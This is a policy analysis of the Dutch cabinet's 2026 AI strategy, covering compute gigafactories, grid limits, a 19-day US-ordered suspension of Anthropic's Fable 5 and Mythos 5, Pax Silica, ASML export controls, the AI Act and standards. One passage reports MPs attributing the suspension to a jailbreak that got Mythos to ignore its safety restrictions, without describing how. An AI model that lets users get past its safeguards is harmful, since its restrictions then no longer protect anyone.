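But the estimate appears to be about ten times too low. The study bases its costs on Nvidia's H100, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second in training. At 40% of full speed, 100,000 H100s would perform about 10²⁶ calculations in a month (2.6 million seconds). A gigafactory would therefore remain useful for longer than the study assumes, although there would still be no Dutch developer to use it.

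The cabinet's use of the Wennink report is also open to dispute. It cited the report in support of leaving gigafactories to the market. But five weeks earlier, Wennink had fully supported a letter asking ministers to give the European tender urgent attention (Eneco, *Nederlandse AI-Gigafabriek*, 2026). Members of the House later asked in written questions whether the cabinet was using the report to disguise a purely budgetary decision.

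Other countries have gone further. The EU now plans seven gigafactories instead of five, according to Sanders in *Kort* (2026). Germany expects a gigafactory to quadruple its national computing power by 2030, according to Business AM's *Duitsland investeert meer in AI, kwantumcomputers en micro-elektronica* (2026). The Dutch cabinet has since set aside €120 million for a European AI project, about a sixth of the contribution Ecorys had considered.

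A private plan for a gigafactory in the port of Rotterdam is still being pursued. Monterie (2026), in *Eerste grote klant voor AI Gigafabriek in Rotterdam*, reported in October that Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, had signed a letter of intent for a substantial part of its computing power. This supports the cabinet's view that the market may build such facilities by itself. But a letter of intent is not a purchase, and Nebius operates internationally, so its interest is weak evidence of demand from Dutch users.

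### Specialised applications or general-purpose models

The choice of sectors makes sense for a country with little capital for AI, because many specialised applications need far less computing power than a leading language model. Van Benthem and colleagues, for example, cited Denmark's Gefion supercomputer, which has 1,528 GPUs, as large enough to train protein models. Dutch companies also have customers and expertise that a foreign AI developer would have to acquire, in fields such as farming and chipmaking equipment.

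Many of these applications may run on general-purpose models from abroad, which is a risk because the supplier can raise its prices or add the same functions to its own product. A Dutch company is better protected if it has data or machines that the supplier lacks than if it only adapts an existing model. The cabinet does not make this distinction when it describes which companies it wants to support.

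The strategy leaves some room for general-purpose models. The Interior Ministry is preparing to test GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, in several projects, and the Apply AI Strategy includes an initiative for advanced European models. In effect, the Netherlands specialises in applications and relies on European partners for the most powerful models. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it works only if those partners succeed and give Dutch companies access. The cabinet gave up one way of securing that access when it declined to reserve capacity at the gigafactories.

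The lack of a Dutch developer is also partly connected to the lack of computing power. The consultants' interviewees warned that investment and skilled work could move to countries with better access to computing power. But developers also need capital and talent, so a gigafactory alone would not create a company able to compete with the leading ones.

### Data centres and the crowded grid

The cabinet wants more AI infrastructure in Europe (action line 1.1) and greener AI (1.4), while it lists data centres' use of energy and space among the risks of AI. It also supports the Commission's aim of tripling data-centre capacity in the EU. But it has not said how much of that growth should take place in the Netherlands, as Monterie (2026) pointed out in *Kabinet blijft vaag over uitbreiding datacenters in Nederland* two days before the strategy appeared.

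The electricity grid limits what can be built. Many regional high-voltage stations are full, and in large parts of the country new users wait years for a connection. According to van Benthem and colleagues, a site would be suitable for a gigafactory only if it had a connection to the national high-voltage grid and a link, preferably direct, to a large source of power such as an offshore wind farm. Otherwise, the gigafactory could compete with households and industry for electricity.

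A data centre on the right site could also help the energy system. Dutch industry is switching to electricity more slowly than expected, which makes new wind farms harder to finance, and a large customer such as a data centre could make up for some of the missing demand. The data centre could also slow down model training when power is scarce and supply its waste heat to homes. These benefits depend on the location and on contracts with grid operators and energy companies, and the strategy provides for neither.

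More efficient chips do not remove the conflict either, because total power consumption still rises if the number of calculations grows faster than the power used for each one falls. The two aims fit together best where the Netherlands sells energy-saving technology abroad, such as the light-based chips on the mission to the United Kingdom. Foreign data centres could then use less electricity without adding to demand on the Dutch grid.

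## How is it meant to reduce dependence and keep access to advanced models?

On 12 June 2026, Dutch users lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the world's most advanced AI models. The US government had imposed export controls on them, and their American developer, Anthropic, switched them off. The Dutch cabinet published its strategy three weeks later. Its second goal, sovereignty, is to make the Netherlands less vulnerable to such decisions. The four action lines under this goal cover risky dependencies, partnerships, Europe's role abroad and the protection of sensitive technology.

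### The suspension of June 2026

Oualhadj and El Boujdaini, two D66 MPs, attributed the suspension to a jailbreak of Mythos, a way of getting the model to ignore its safety restrictions. They understood that only people without US citizenship had lost access. But Aerdts told the House on 30 June that Anthropic had suspended both models for everyone, including Americans (*Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI*, 2026). A few days earlier, the US government had allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 again to 100 cybersecurity and infrastructure companies. Both models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

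The interruption lasted 19 days. The cabinet did not estimate how many Dutch companies it affected or what it cost them. Aerdts thought the direct effect on competitiveness was small because companies could switch to other good models, some of them open source, and their American competitors had also lost Fable and Mythos. She added that a similar decision might do more harm in future because it is unclear how the market will develop.

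On 31 August, the two D66 MPs received a longer reply, *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* (Aerdts, 2026). Aerdts confirmed that the cabinet had received no warning and that Europe had no say in the decision and no way to appeal. She also wrote that no European model was as good as Fable or Mythos, but that open models, which users can download and run themselves, were coming close. Much of what an AI system can do also depends on the software around the model, known as the harness.

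The cabinet's low estimate depends on circumstances that could change. American companies also lost access this time, but the next US order could apply only to foreigners. Many of the alternatives are American as well. When MPs asked whether models from OpenAI and Google carried the same risk, Aerdts did not discuss those companies separately, but wrote that the Netherlands becomes more dependent whenever organisations build frontier models from outside the EU into their processes. Her estimate applied to a ban on a single model, so it is little help in predicting what would happen if Washington restricted several developers at once. Open models offer better protection, because nobody else can switch off a copy that a company already runs on its own computers.

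The consequences could be more serious for cybersecurity. Mythos is good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic had shared it with selected organisations in vital sectors so that they could find them before attackers did. Aerdts cited independent research showing that other models can often find such flaws too. She wrote that in the longer term, companies without frontier models may become less able to find and repair them. The cabinet still advises restraint in relying on a non-European model for this work, because of the dependence it creates. Dutch organisations that follow this advice may have to accept weaker tools until Europe has better ones.

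The Cybersecurity Act (*Cyberbeveiligingswet*), in force since 15 August 2026, makes government bodies and operators of vital infrastructure responsible for their own precautions. They need a continuity plan that covers the risk of losing a model they use. The government gives advice but does not write exit plans for them. It also does not publish its analyses of strategic dependencies or any preparations for geopolitical incidents. MPs can ask for a confidential briefing, but outsiders cannot judge how well prepared the state is.

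### Risky dependencies and European alternatives

Under action line 2.1, the Dutch government wants to work with other EU countries to reduce risky dependencies, and it encourages the development and use of open and European language models. Where Europe lacks advanced AI of its own, the Netherlands will work with EU partners to get access to it, with safeguards for security, reliability and fundamental rights.

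The strategy has no test for a risky dependency, but the cabinet's general policy does. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026) contains the cabinet's description of it, which has three steps:

1. **Is there a dependency?** The Netherlands imports a lot of a product, service or technology compared with what it produces, and the imports come from a few countries outside the EU. Dependencies can also arise in ownership, knowledge, innovation or investment.
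2. **Is it strategic?** The product is crucial to public interests, or the dependency threatens vital processes or could give outsiders access to sensitive information.
3. **Is it risky?** The government assesses how likely the supply is to be interrupted.

Frontier models meet the first condition, and the June suspension showed that the supply can stop without warning. The second step is harder to apply because it depends on what Dutch organisations use the models for. The cabinet also gives no thresholds, such as how many countries count as "a few".

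The government does not have a complete picture of its own suppliers. A House committee debate on 30 September centred on how the state could know which suppliers it depended on if it did not know which ones it was paying. Reijner (2026) reported in *Frustraties in de Commissie Digitale Zaken* that the issue frustrated both the MPs and the two state secretaries, and that there was no extra money.

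The cabinet is trying to increase demand for European AI, starting with the government itself. Its policy on generative AI already states a preference for European products. Aerdts was pleased that colleagues elsewhere in Europe were switching to suppliers such as Mistral and ChapsVision, and wants the Dutch government to do the same.

The European Commission's draft Cloud and AI Development Act would go further by letting public buyers give priority to European companies. The cabinet is generally cautious about such preferences, but thinks a targeted one could make sense for cloud services and AI, as long as it does not hinder like-minded trading partners. If the United States counts as one of those partners, the preference would do little to reduce the dependence that caused the problem in June.

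On the supply side, the Netherlands supports or is considering several European projects:

- OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM are developing open language models that work in many languages.
- More than 100 companies and research organisations from twelve EU countries are building shared software for decentralised cloud computing. Total investment from 2024 to 2031 is about €4 billion, including state aid.
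- France, Germany and the Commission are working on a Frontier AI initiative, a new public-private organisation that would develop advanced AI systems.

The Frontier AI initiative comes closest to a European answer to Fable and Mythos. By the end of August, the Netherlands had told the Commission that it was interested, with reservations, and was looking into how it could contribute. In September, the cabinet set aside €120 million for what *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) described as an EU-wide AI project, which appears to be this initiative. Aerdts did not say when a top-level European model might be ready. She said it would require computing power, capital, talent and good data, and declined to reconsider the cabinet's decision not to fund a gigafactory.

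Until such a model exists, access will depend largely on American developers, and the cabinet has not explained how it would secure it. A contract offers limited protection, because a company must obey an export ban even if that means breaking the contract. When the Volt leader Laurens Dassen asked whether the cabinet would try to bring companies such as Anthropic to Europe, Aerdts replied that it was constantly in touch with leading international companies about settling there. An American developer that opened a Dutch office could create jobs, but it would still be subject to US export law.

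An agreement between governments, for example on notice periods or exemptions for allies, would address the problem more directly. The strategy comes closest to this in action line 3.4, with a promise to work for international agreements that also cover access to AI. But that line is meant to prevent misuse and escalation, so such agreements could just as well restrict access.

### Partnerships with other countries

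In April 2026 the cabinet told MPs that separating completely from American suppliers was not in the Dutch interest, partly because the country needs reliable cloud services and access to high-quality products. Under action line 2.2, the cabinet wants to stay connected to the leading AI countries "where possible and desirable", strengthen ties with countries in key positions in the value chain, and cooperate with like-minded middle powers. The partnerships could cover chips, critical raw materials, cloud infrastructure, defence innovation and research. Embassies will get more expertise on AI, and the government plans to talk to AI companies more often, at political level where necessary.

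In its AI vision published in November, the cabinet named Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as the middle powers it had in mind, alongside other EU countries. According to Gore-Langton, it also wants "stable and predictable relations" with the United States and China.

The Clingendael Institute had suggested all four countries in March, in a policy brief for the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes (2026), in *AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World*, proposed "trusted AI partnerships" and distinguished between two types of partner:

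- With technologically advanced countries, the Netherlands and other EU members would develop AI together and agree on a common approach to governing it. Besides the four countries the cabinet later named, the brief lists India and Brazil.
- Developing countries would get an alternative to American and Chinese models, as well as help with regulating and auditing AI. Earlier Clingendael research had looked at Indonesia, South Africa, India, Kenya, Egypt and Vietnam, and found demand for Dutch agricultural technology and cybersecurity in all six.

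A partnership could combine up to six elements: training and exchange of talent, governance, applications for particular sectors, infrastructure, critical resources, and a human-centred approach that avoids tying users to one supplier. Heijmans and colleagues also wanted EU countries to specialise, because if each made its own offer in every sector, those offers would probably not be good enough to compete with the United States and China. The Netherlands would, for example, work with Denmark on AI governance, Germany on robotics and Estonia on digital public services.

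These partnerships would reduce other countries' dependence more than Dutch dependence. They could help the Netherlands obtain raw materials and find customers, but would not give it a frontier model. Cooperation could give the Netherlands and the middle powers more weight in negotiations with American suppliers, if they agree on what to ask for. Heijmans and colleagues present their brief as a first exploration, and it contains no cost estimates.

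### A common European voice

Under action line 2.3, the cabinet wants AI to become a regular part of the EU's foreign, security and defence policy and of its digital and cyber partnerships. The Commission and the member states would coordinate what they tell other governments and technology companies, including companies that Europe depends on. The cabinet is counting on the size of the EU market, with 450 million relatively wealthy consumers, to give the message more weight.

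The EU has had an International Digital Strategy since June 2025. Its new elements include the EU Tech Business Offer, which links partner countries to European technology companies, and a worldwide network of digital partnerships. The Commission also wants access to the EU market and participation in the partnerships to depend on compliance with EU rules such as the AI Act.

According to the Tweede Kamer report, the Dutch cabinet supports the EU strategy but notes that it has no clear priorities and no indicators of success, and that it leaves out some important digital subjects. The strategy also gives the EU no new powers. The cabinet assumes that existing regulators would check compliance, but wants clearer criteria for starting, continuing or changing a partnership when a country does not follow the rules.

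The cabinet wants to firmly establish the EU's external AI policy during the Dutch presidency in 2029. For six months, Dutch ministers will chair most meetings of the Council, where the member states negotiate. They can put AI on the agenda and broker compromises, but they can't impose an outcome, and most EU foreign policy decisions require unanimity. The presidency also begins about three years after the strategy appeared, whereas Fable and Mythos disappeared and returned within three weeks. Much therefore depends on what happens before 2029, and the cabinet promises to use those years too.

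### Protecting sensitive technology

Action line 2.4 aims to keep Dutch knowledge and technology out of the wrong hands. The cabinet intends to use existing national and European powers to control exports, screen foreign investments and prevent unwanted leaks of advanced AI knowledge. Compute governance is the only measure the cabinet promises to explore rather than use.

**Dual-use export control** applies to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. An EU regulation provides the legal framework, and national governments decide whether to grant each licence by looking at who will use the product and for what purpose. Sjoerdsma (2026) stressed in his 15 June answers to MPs that Dutch policy does not single out countries, that officials judge each application on its merits, and that export control is not an export ban.

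AI software is harder to control than a chipmaking machine, which has to be shipped, installed and maintained, because someone can copy a model file and send it abroad. The US government was able to stop the use of Fable and Mythos because customers reach them online through systems that Anthropic can shut off. That would not work with an open model that people have already downloaded. The strategy does not specify which AI applications the Netherlands wants to control.

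**Investment screening** lets the government examine a takeover before it goes through. Since 2023, a Dutch law has required companies to report certain investments in vital providers and businesses with sensitive technology. The government can approve the deal, attach conditions or forbid it.

In late May 2026, the Dutch government blocked the American takeover of Solvinity, the Dutch company that runs the DigiD login system. It feared that American authorities could use US law to access data in the Netherlands, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Solvinity doesn't develop AI, but the same concern would arise if a foreign company wanted to buy a Dutch AI supplier that handles sensitive data. Strict screening of takeovers could deter the foreign investors the cabinet is trying to attract under action line 1.2.

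**Compute governance** relies on the fact that hardware is easier to supervise than software. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers and use a lot of electricity. Governments could take advantage of this in several ways:

- require developers to report training runs above a certain amount of compute
- make cloud companies check who is renting large amounts of it
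- keep a register of advanced chips or verify where they are
- restrict exports of chips or of the machines that make them

Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the EU already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must then assess the risks and look for vulnerabilities, under the supervision of the European AI Office.

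Compute is an imperfect measure, however. As training methods improve, developers need less of it to reach the same result, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. Running a finished model also takes far less compute than training it, so supervising large training runs does not help much once a model has leaked. The Netherlands also can't do much alone, because most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States. Its strongest means of influence are the machines that chip manufacturers need.

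### Does ASML give the Netherlands leverage?

In its strategy, the government calls the Dutch chip industry indispensable to the global AI value chain and expects economic and diplomatic benefits from this role. As an example, it says the Netherlands was the driving force behind the Semicon Coalition, a group of EU countries that wants to strengthen the European chip industry.

The claim rests mainly on ASML, a company that makes lithography machines, which use light to print tiny patterns on silicon. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and no other company makes them. Manufacturers need them to produce the most advanced chips, including those that train frontier models. ASML also sells older, less advanced machines that are still important to chip factories in China and elsewhere.

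ASML needs a Dutch licence to export its advanced machines, so formally the decision lies with the government in The Hague. But the United States has considerable influence over it. ASML has not been able to sell its most advanced machines to China since 2019, and a bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would extend the restrictions to less advanced ones. Sjoerdsma (2026) described to MPs on 12 May how the bill would work:

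1. The US government would first try to agree on common export controls with allies that make essential chip equipment.
2. Under those controls, governments would normally refuse licences for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries that the US State Department considers a concern.
3. If the allies did not agree in time, the United States could restrict exports from their territory under its own law.
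4. ASML might also need a licence to maintain machines it has already sold, and the authorities would normally refuse it.

The Dutch cabinet shares American concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology, but objects to the third step because it believes each country should decide on its own exports. Prime Minister Jetten and two of his ministers raised the issue in the United States during a visit by the Dutch royal couple. Sjoerdsma returned to Washington in June and again criticised the American plans (Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma hekelt plannen VS voor nieuwe exportbeperkingen ASML* (2026)).

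On 30 November, Bart Groothuis, a member of the European Parliament for the VVD, warned against an American chip bill and said that the Dutch were not a "vassal state" (WNL, 2026, *Europarlemtariër Groothuis waarschuwt voor Amerikaanse chipwet*). In early December, Congress was still considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill (The Washington Sun, 2026, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*).

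Using ASML's position as leverage would mean withholding machines or maintenance, which would be costly. China accounted for 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expected about 20% in 2026, according to figures in an MP's question to Sjoerdsma. The cabinet expects broad restrictions to reduce Dutch chip companies' revenue and weaken their market position.

China could also retaliate. It has adopted a decree that allows it to take countermeasures against foreign laws with effects outside their own territory, and it has announced a list of organisations and people that help carry out such laws. A Dutch company could therefore face American penalties for ignoring the MATCH Act and Chinese penalties for complying with it.

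Stopping maintenance would have the fastest effect, but the damage would spread far beyond the intended target. Gore-Langton compared it to 2025, when China blocked exports of chips made by Nexperia and carmakers around the world ran short within weeks. Refusing to sell new machines would work more slowly, because factories could keep using the ones they have.

It would be even harder to use ASML against the United States, for instance in response to another ban on AI models. The Netherlands would be withholding machines from an ally it relies on for security, and possibly from factories that make the chips European AI companies need. Doing so would also contradict the cabinet's principle that export control is a targeted measure to protect national security. The cabinet has not threatened to do this.

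ASML gives other countries a good reason to involve the Netherlands in talks about chips. It has been less useful for keeping access to AI models, since the cabinet received no warning before the suspension in June.

### Pax Silica

Eleven days after Anthropic switched off its models, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure supply chains for AI and other advanced technologies. The signing in Washington probably took place on Tuesday 23 June, the date Gore-Langton gave. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026) gives its own date, 24 June, but DutchNews had already reported the signing by early that morning, Washington time.

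The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The partners want to cooperate on critical minerals, energy, chips, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and to become less dependent on vulnerable supply chains, especially Chinese ones. By August 2026 the Pax Silica declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). A separate AI Opportunity Statement, which focuses more on access to AI, had 35.

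The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new chip policies. The Netherlands therefore kept control over its export licences when it signed, but gained no right to use American models. The US government could restrict another model without breaking any obligation under the declaration.

The main objection is that Pax Silica could make the Netherlands more dependent on the United States while the cabinet is trying to reduce that dependence. Dutch companies that replace Chinese suppliers with American ones would depend on the United States instead of China. Membership could also make it harder for the Netherlands to refuse American requests for stricter controls on ASML. The Elcano Royal Institute cites the newsletter writer Emilio García, who sees Pax Silica as an American attempt to regulate the supply chain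 worldwide.

The cabinet defends its decision on several grounds:

- **Economic security.** Cooperation with other important chip and AI countries should make the whole value chain more resilient, from raw materials to finished products.
- **Economic benefits.** Membership should help the Netherlands keep its leading role in chips, attract more financing for AI and create high-tech jobs. The Government of the Netherlands gives no figures for these benefits.
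- **European coordination.** The Netherlands attended the launch in December but waited to sign until it could act together with its European partners. The European Commission joined on behalf of the EU in the same week.
- **Influence in Washington.** By acting as a reliable partner, the cabinet hopes to convince Congress that the existing restrictions on ASML are sufficient.

The European Commission similarly argues in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that international cooperation contributes to Europe's technological sovereignty, alongside its own plans to strengthen the European chip supply chain.

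The economic security argument for Pax Silica is the most convincing, because no country can build the chip supply chain alone and several of the countries the Netherlands needs are members. Japan, Singapore and South Korea, three of the four middle powers outside the EU that the cabinet named in November, were among the founders. The Netherlands can work with them there, but under American leadership. If it wants to use those relationships to reduce its dependence on the United States, it will also need agreements with them outside the partnership.

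There is less evidence so far for the hope of influencing Congress, since Dutch politicians were still campaigning against an American chip bill five months after the signing. The strategy appeared ten days after the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, but it does not mention Pax Silica or explain how membership fits with the goal of sovereignty.

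## Which international rules and technical standards does it promote?

The Netherlands wants other countries to base their AI rules on the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. In its strategy, the government calls them reference points for a risk-based approach that combines safety and human rights. The civilian part of action line 3.1 covers this goal, while 3.2 covers technical standards and part of 3.3 covers human rights.

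The three texts differ a great deal in legal force:

| Text | Legal force | Whom it binds | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Law that applies directly in every EU country | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | Partly in application; high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Treaty, binding once in force | Countries that ratify it, and the EU | 21 signatories and one ratification by 23 October; not in force |
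| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | Not binding | Nobody, although 193 countries adopted it | Governments use it to assess their own policy |

### The AI Act after the changes of 2026

The AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for high-risk systems, and obliges companies to disclose their use of chatbots and deepfakes. It has separate rules for general-purpose models. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside inspection, such as a lift or a medical device, or because of what people use it for. In *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), the Government of the Netherlands counted about 30 high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, recruitment and border control.

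EU governments gave final approval to a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 29 June 2026, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Dutch cabinet adopted its strategy four days later. With the amendments, the timetable is as follows:

| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as manipulative AI and the untargeted collection of facial images |
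| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material; duty to mark AI-generated content for systems that were on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in the eight areas |
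| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in products |

In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council said the postponement was needed mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that have to supervise companies were late. The delay is 16 months for the eight areas and 12 months for products. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same type and model to private customers afterwards without meeting the requirements, unless it significantly changes the design.

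Some other amendments also relax the act. Companies must still help their staff understand AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. Most of the act will no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write comparable requirements into the EU's machinery rules by August 2028.

The EU made other parts of the act stricter. The new bans cover systems designed to make the forbidden images. They also cover general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images with them and the supplier has not taken reasonable precautions. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to inspect the offices of companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models, and to impose daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover.

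All this makes the act harder to promote abroad. No company has yet had to meet its core provisions, the high-risk requirements, so Dutch diplomats can explain how these are meant to work but have no results to show from practice.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and it applies to AI that could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), countries that join have to:

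- assess the risks of AI systems repeatedly and take measures against them
- make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system
- give people an effective remedy if AI violates their human rights
- set up independent supervision
- consider whether some uses of AI call for a ban or a moratorium

The convention leaves governments a lot of freedom. They must apply it to public authorities, but can choose other suitable measures for private companies. It does not cover defence, and it exempts national security and most research on systems that are not yet in use. It creates a conference at which the parties consult one another, but no court or regulator. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, so the convention should change little for Dutch businesses.

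On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The convention enters into force a little over three months after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, so it could not take effect before February 2027.

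The Netherlands has not signed the convention and does not plan to sign it separately, because the AI Act already covers most of its content. On that ground, the Council of the European Union, where the member states decide, concluded that the EU alone has the power to join and that "only the Union should become a party". It completed the EU's decision to join on 21 April with *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). Once the convention is in force, it will bind the Netherlands through the EU. The legal reasoning is sound, but Dutch diplomats have to ask other governments to sign a convention that their own government has not signed.

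This arrangement also makes the ratifications harder to collect. All 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe, but they will not ratify separately, and the EU itself is not a member. The three ratifications by Council member states must therefore come from the other 19. Fifteen of those have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

The cabinet wants as many countries as possible to join the convention. In its December 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, it wrote that the Netherlands was one of the first countries to try out the convention with HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This experience could help persuade governments that fear the convention will be a lot of work.

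### The UNESCO recommendation

UNESCO, the UN organisation for education, science and culture, has the widest support of the three. All 193 member states adopted its recommendation in 2021. The Netherlands helped write it and was the first European country to complete the accompanying Readiness Assessment, in which a government compares its AI policy with UNESCO's principles. Curaçao, also part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands, was the first small island developing state to do so.

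The cabinet told the House that the Netherlands was well advanced in the ethical development and use of AI, and had ranked first in the Global Index on Responsible AI in 2024. The assessment also included recommendations on investment and talent, two weaknesses that come up again in the strategy's economic goal.

The recommendation has broad support, but the fact that both the Netherlands and China adopted it suggests that governments can read very different policies into it. It still gives Dutch diplomats a starting point for talks with countries that are unlikely to copy the AI Act or cannot yet join the convention. These include many countries in the Global South, where the Dutch government would like its policy instruments to serve as examples.

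### How a technical standard gives a law its content

A law such as the AI Act contains general duties. A technical standard describes how to fulfil them: what to test, how to measure it and what to write down. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the European AI standards as a way to turn the legal requirements into "concrete processes and workflows". For software that ranks job applicants, for example, this would work as follows:

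1. **The EU sets the duty.** The supplier must manage the software's risks and check its data for bias that could lead to discrimination.
2. **The Commission requests a standard.** It asks the European standardisation organisations, which bring together experts from companies, governments and other groups.
3. **The experts agree on a method.** They decide, for instance, which groups of applicants a supplier should compare and how to document the differences.
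4. **The Commission publishes a reference to the standard** in the EU's Official Journal, if it considers the standard good enough.
5. **The supplier follows the standard.** Supervisors then presume that the software meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The supplier may use another method, but has to show for itself that this is sufficient.
6. **The supplier assesses the software and sells it throughout the EU.** For recruitment software, its own assessment is enough. Some other systems need approval from an outside body.

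Many of the political choices are therefore made in the third step. The law forbids discrimination, but the experts largely determine how large a difference between applicants a supplier must investigate. Companies that can afford to send staff to years of meetings have an advantage over small firms and human rights organisations. The cabinet wants standards to explicitly consider human rights, the rule of law and effects on society, but these are much harder to measure than, for example, the strength of a lift cable.

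Standards also affect where companies can sell their products. If two markets use different standards, a Dutch supplier may have to develop and test a product twice, which is a bigger problem for a small company than for Google or Microsoft. In the strategy, the cabinet warns that China is trying hard to shape international standards to fit its own interests and state-centred views.

The cabinet's most specific plan for a larger Dutch role is an international AI Standards and Policy Network. It would connect governments, standardisation organisations and policymakers, and help them apply international standards in compatible ways. Even without writing standards itself, the network could help countries that have no experts to send to the negotiations, and officials who write AI laws without knowing which standards already exist. The Netherlands also supports a training programme, the Capacity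 Building Journey for AI standards.

The cabinet does not name the network's members or give a budget or starting date. It also does not say what the Netherlands would do if an international standard protected rights less well than the European one. Promoting that standard would help exporters but could weaken the European norms the cabinet wants to spread.

### Can European rules become the world standard?

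The cabinet believes European AI rules could become the world standard because the EU has a large market and was the first to regulate AI broadly. When companies or governments elsewhere adopt EU rules, often to do business in Europe, observers call it the Brussels effect. In December 2025 the cabinet saw a sign of this effect in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral had signed.

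That is good evidence that large developers want to stay on the European market, but weaker evidence that they apply European rules elsewhere, since a company can follow the code only for its European customers.

The cabinet writes that various countries already use the AI Act as a reference for their own legislation, and cites South Korea's AI Basic Act and Brazil's bill 2338/2023 in a footnote.

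Like the AI Act, **South Korea's** law, in force since January 2026, sets duties for "high-impact" AI and requires companies to label AI-generated content. But it also aims to promote the Korean AI industry and, unlike the AI Act, has no list of banned practices. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, whereas the EU can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover for the most serious violations.

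**Brazil's** bill is closer to the European model. It would ban uses that pose an excessive risk and impose requirements on high-risk systems. The Brazilian Senate approved it in December 2024, but it was still a bill when the Dutch cabinet cited it a year and a half later. It may be evidence that legislators have studied the AI Act, but it did not bind companies in Brazil.

The two examples support the cabinet's modest claim that other countries use the AI Act as a reference, but they do not show that the Act is becoming the world standard. Neither country had signed the Council of Europe convention by late October, and South Korea adopted the idea of regulating by risk without the European penalties.

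Other evidence points against the claim. The cabinet itself wrote in December 2025 that the dominant view was that European digital law restricts innovation. By then, the United States had published an AI plan based on deregulation and exporting American technology, and China had presented its own plan for global AI governance. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk AI, which gives other governments a reason to wait too.

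The cabinet also writes that European rules carry more weight abroad if Europe enforces them well and can develop its own technology. Neither condition is fully met, because Europe cannot show how well it enforces most of the rules for high-risk AI before the end of 2027, and it depends on others for the most advanced models. Other countries therefore seem more likely to adopt European concepts, such as high-risk AI, than the whole AI Act.

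### Dutch supervision as an example

The cabinet claims a leading role in sharing knowledge about AI supervision. The Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI), for instance, supported a worldwide network of AI supervisors that started at a UNESCO forum. At home, the Government of the Netherlands presented its plan for supervising the AI Act on 20 April 2026. It wants to give the work to ten existing authorities instead of founding a new one:

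- The **Dutch Data Protection Authority** (AP) gets the largest share: nearly all the bans, most transparency duties, and high-risk uses in areas such as education, work, policing and migration.
- The **RDI** is the central contact point and coordinates the system together with the AP. It also supervises AI in critical infrastructure, with the transport inspectorate.
- The **financial supervisors**, AFM and DNB, cover banks and insurers.
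- The **product inspectorates** keep the products they already check. The food and consumer product authority, for example, is responsible for toys, and the health inspectorate for medical devices.
- The **procurator general at the Supreme Court** and the **chair of the Council of State's judicial division** each supervise AI used by part of the judiciary.

The main advantage is that companies can deal with an authority they already know. The drawback is that ten authorities may interpret the same law differently, and each needs people who understand AI. The cabinet wants to keep the work from becoming even more scattered by giving the AP every area without an obvious supervisor. Within the AP, AI supervision will be separate from privacy supervision and have its own board member.

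The authorities will also run a joint "sandbox", in which developers can ask for legal and technical advice while still working on a product. The authorities cannot suspend rules for participants and do not offer computing power or data. The EU has moved the deadline for setting up such sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027.

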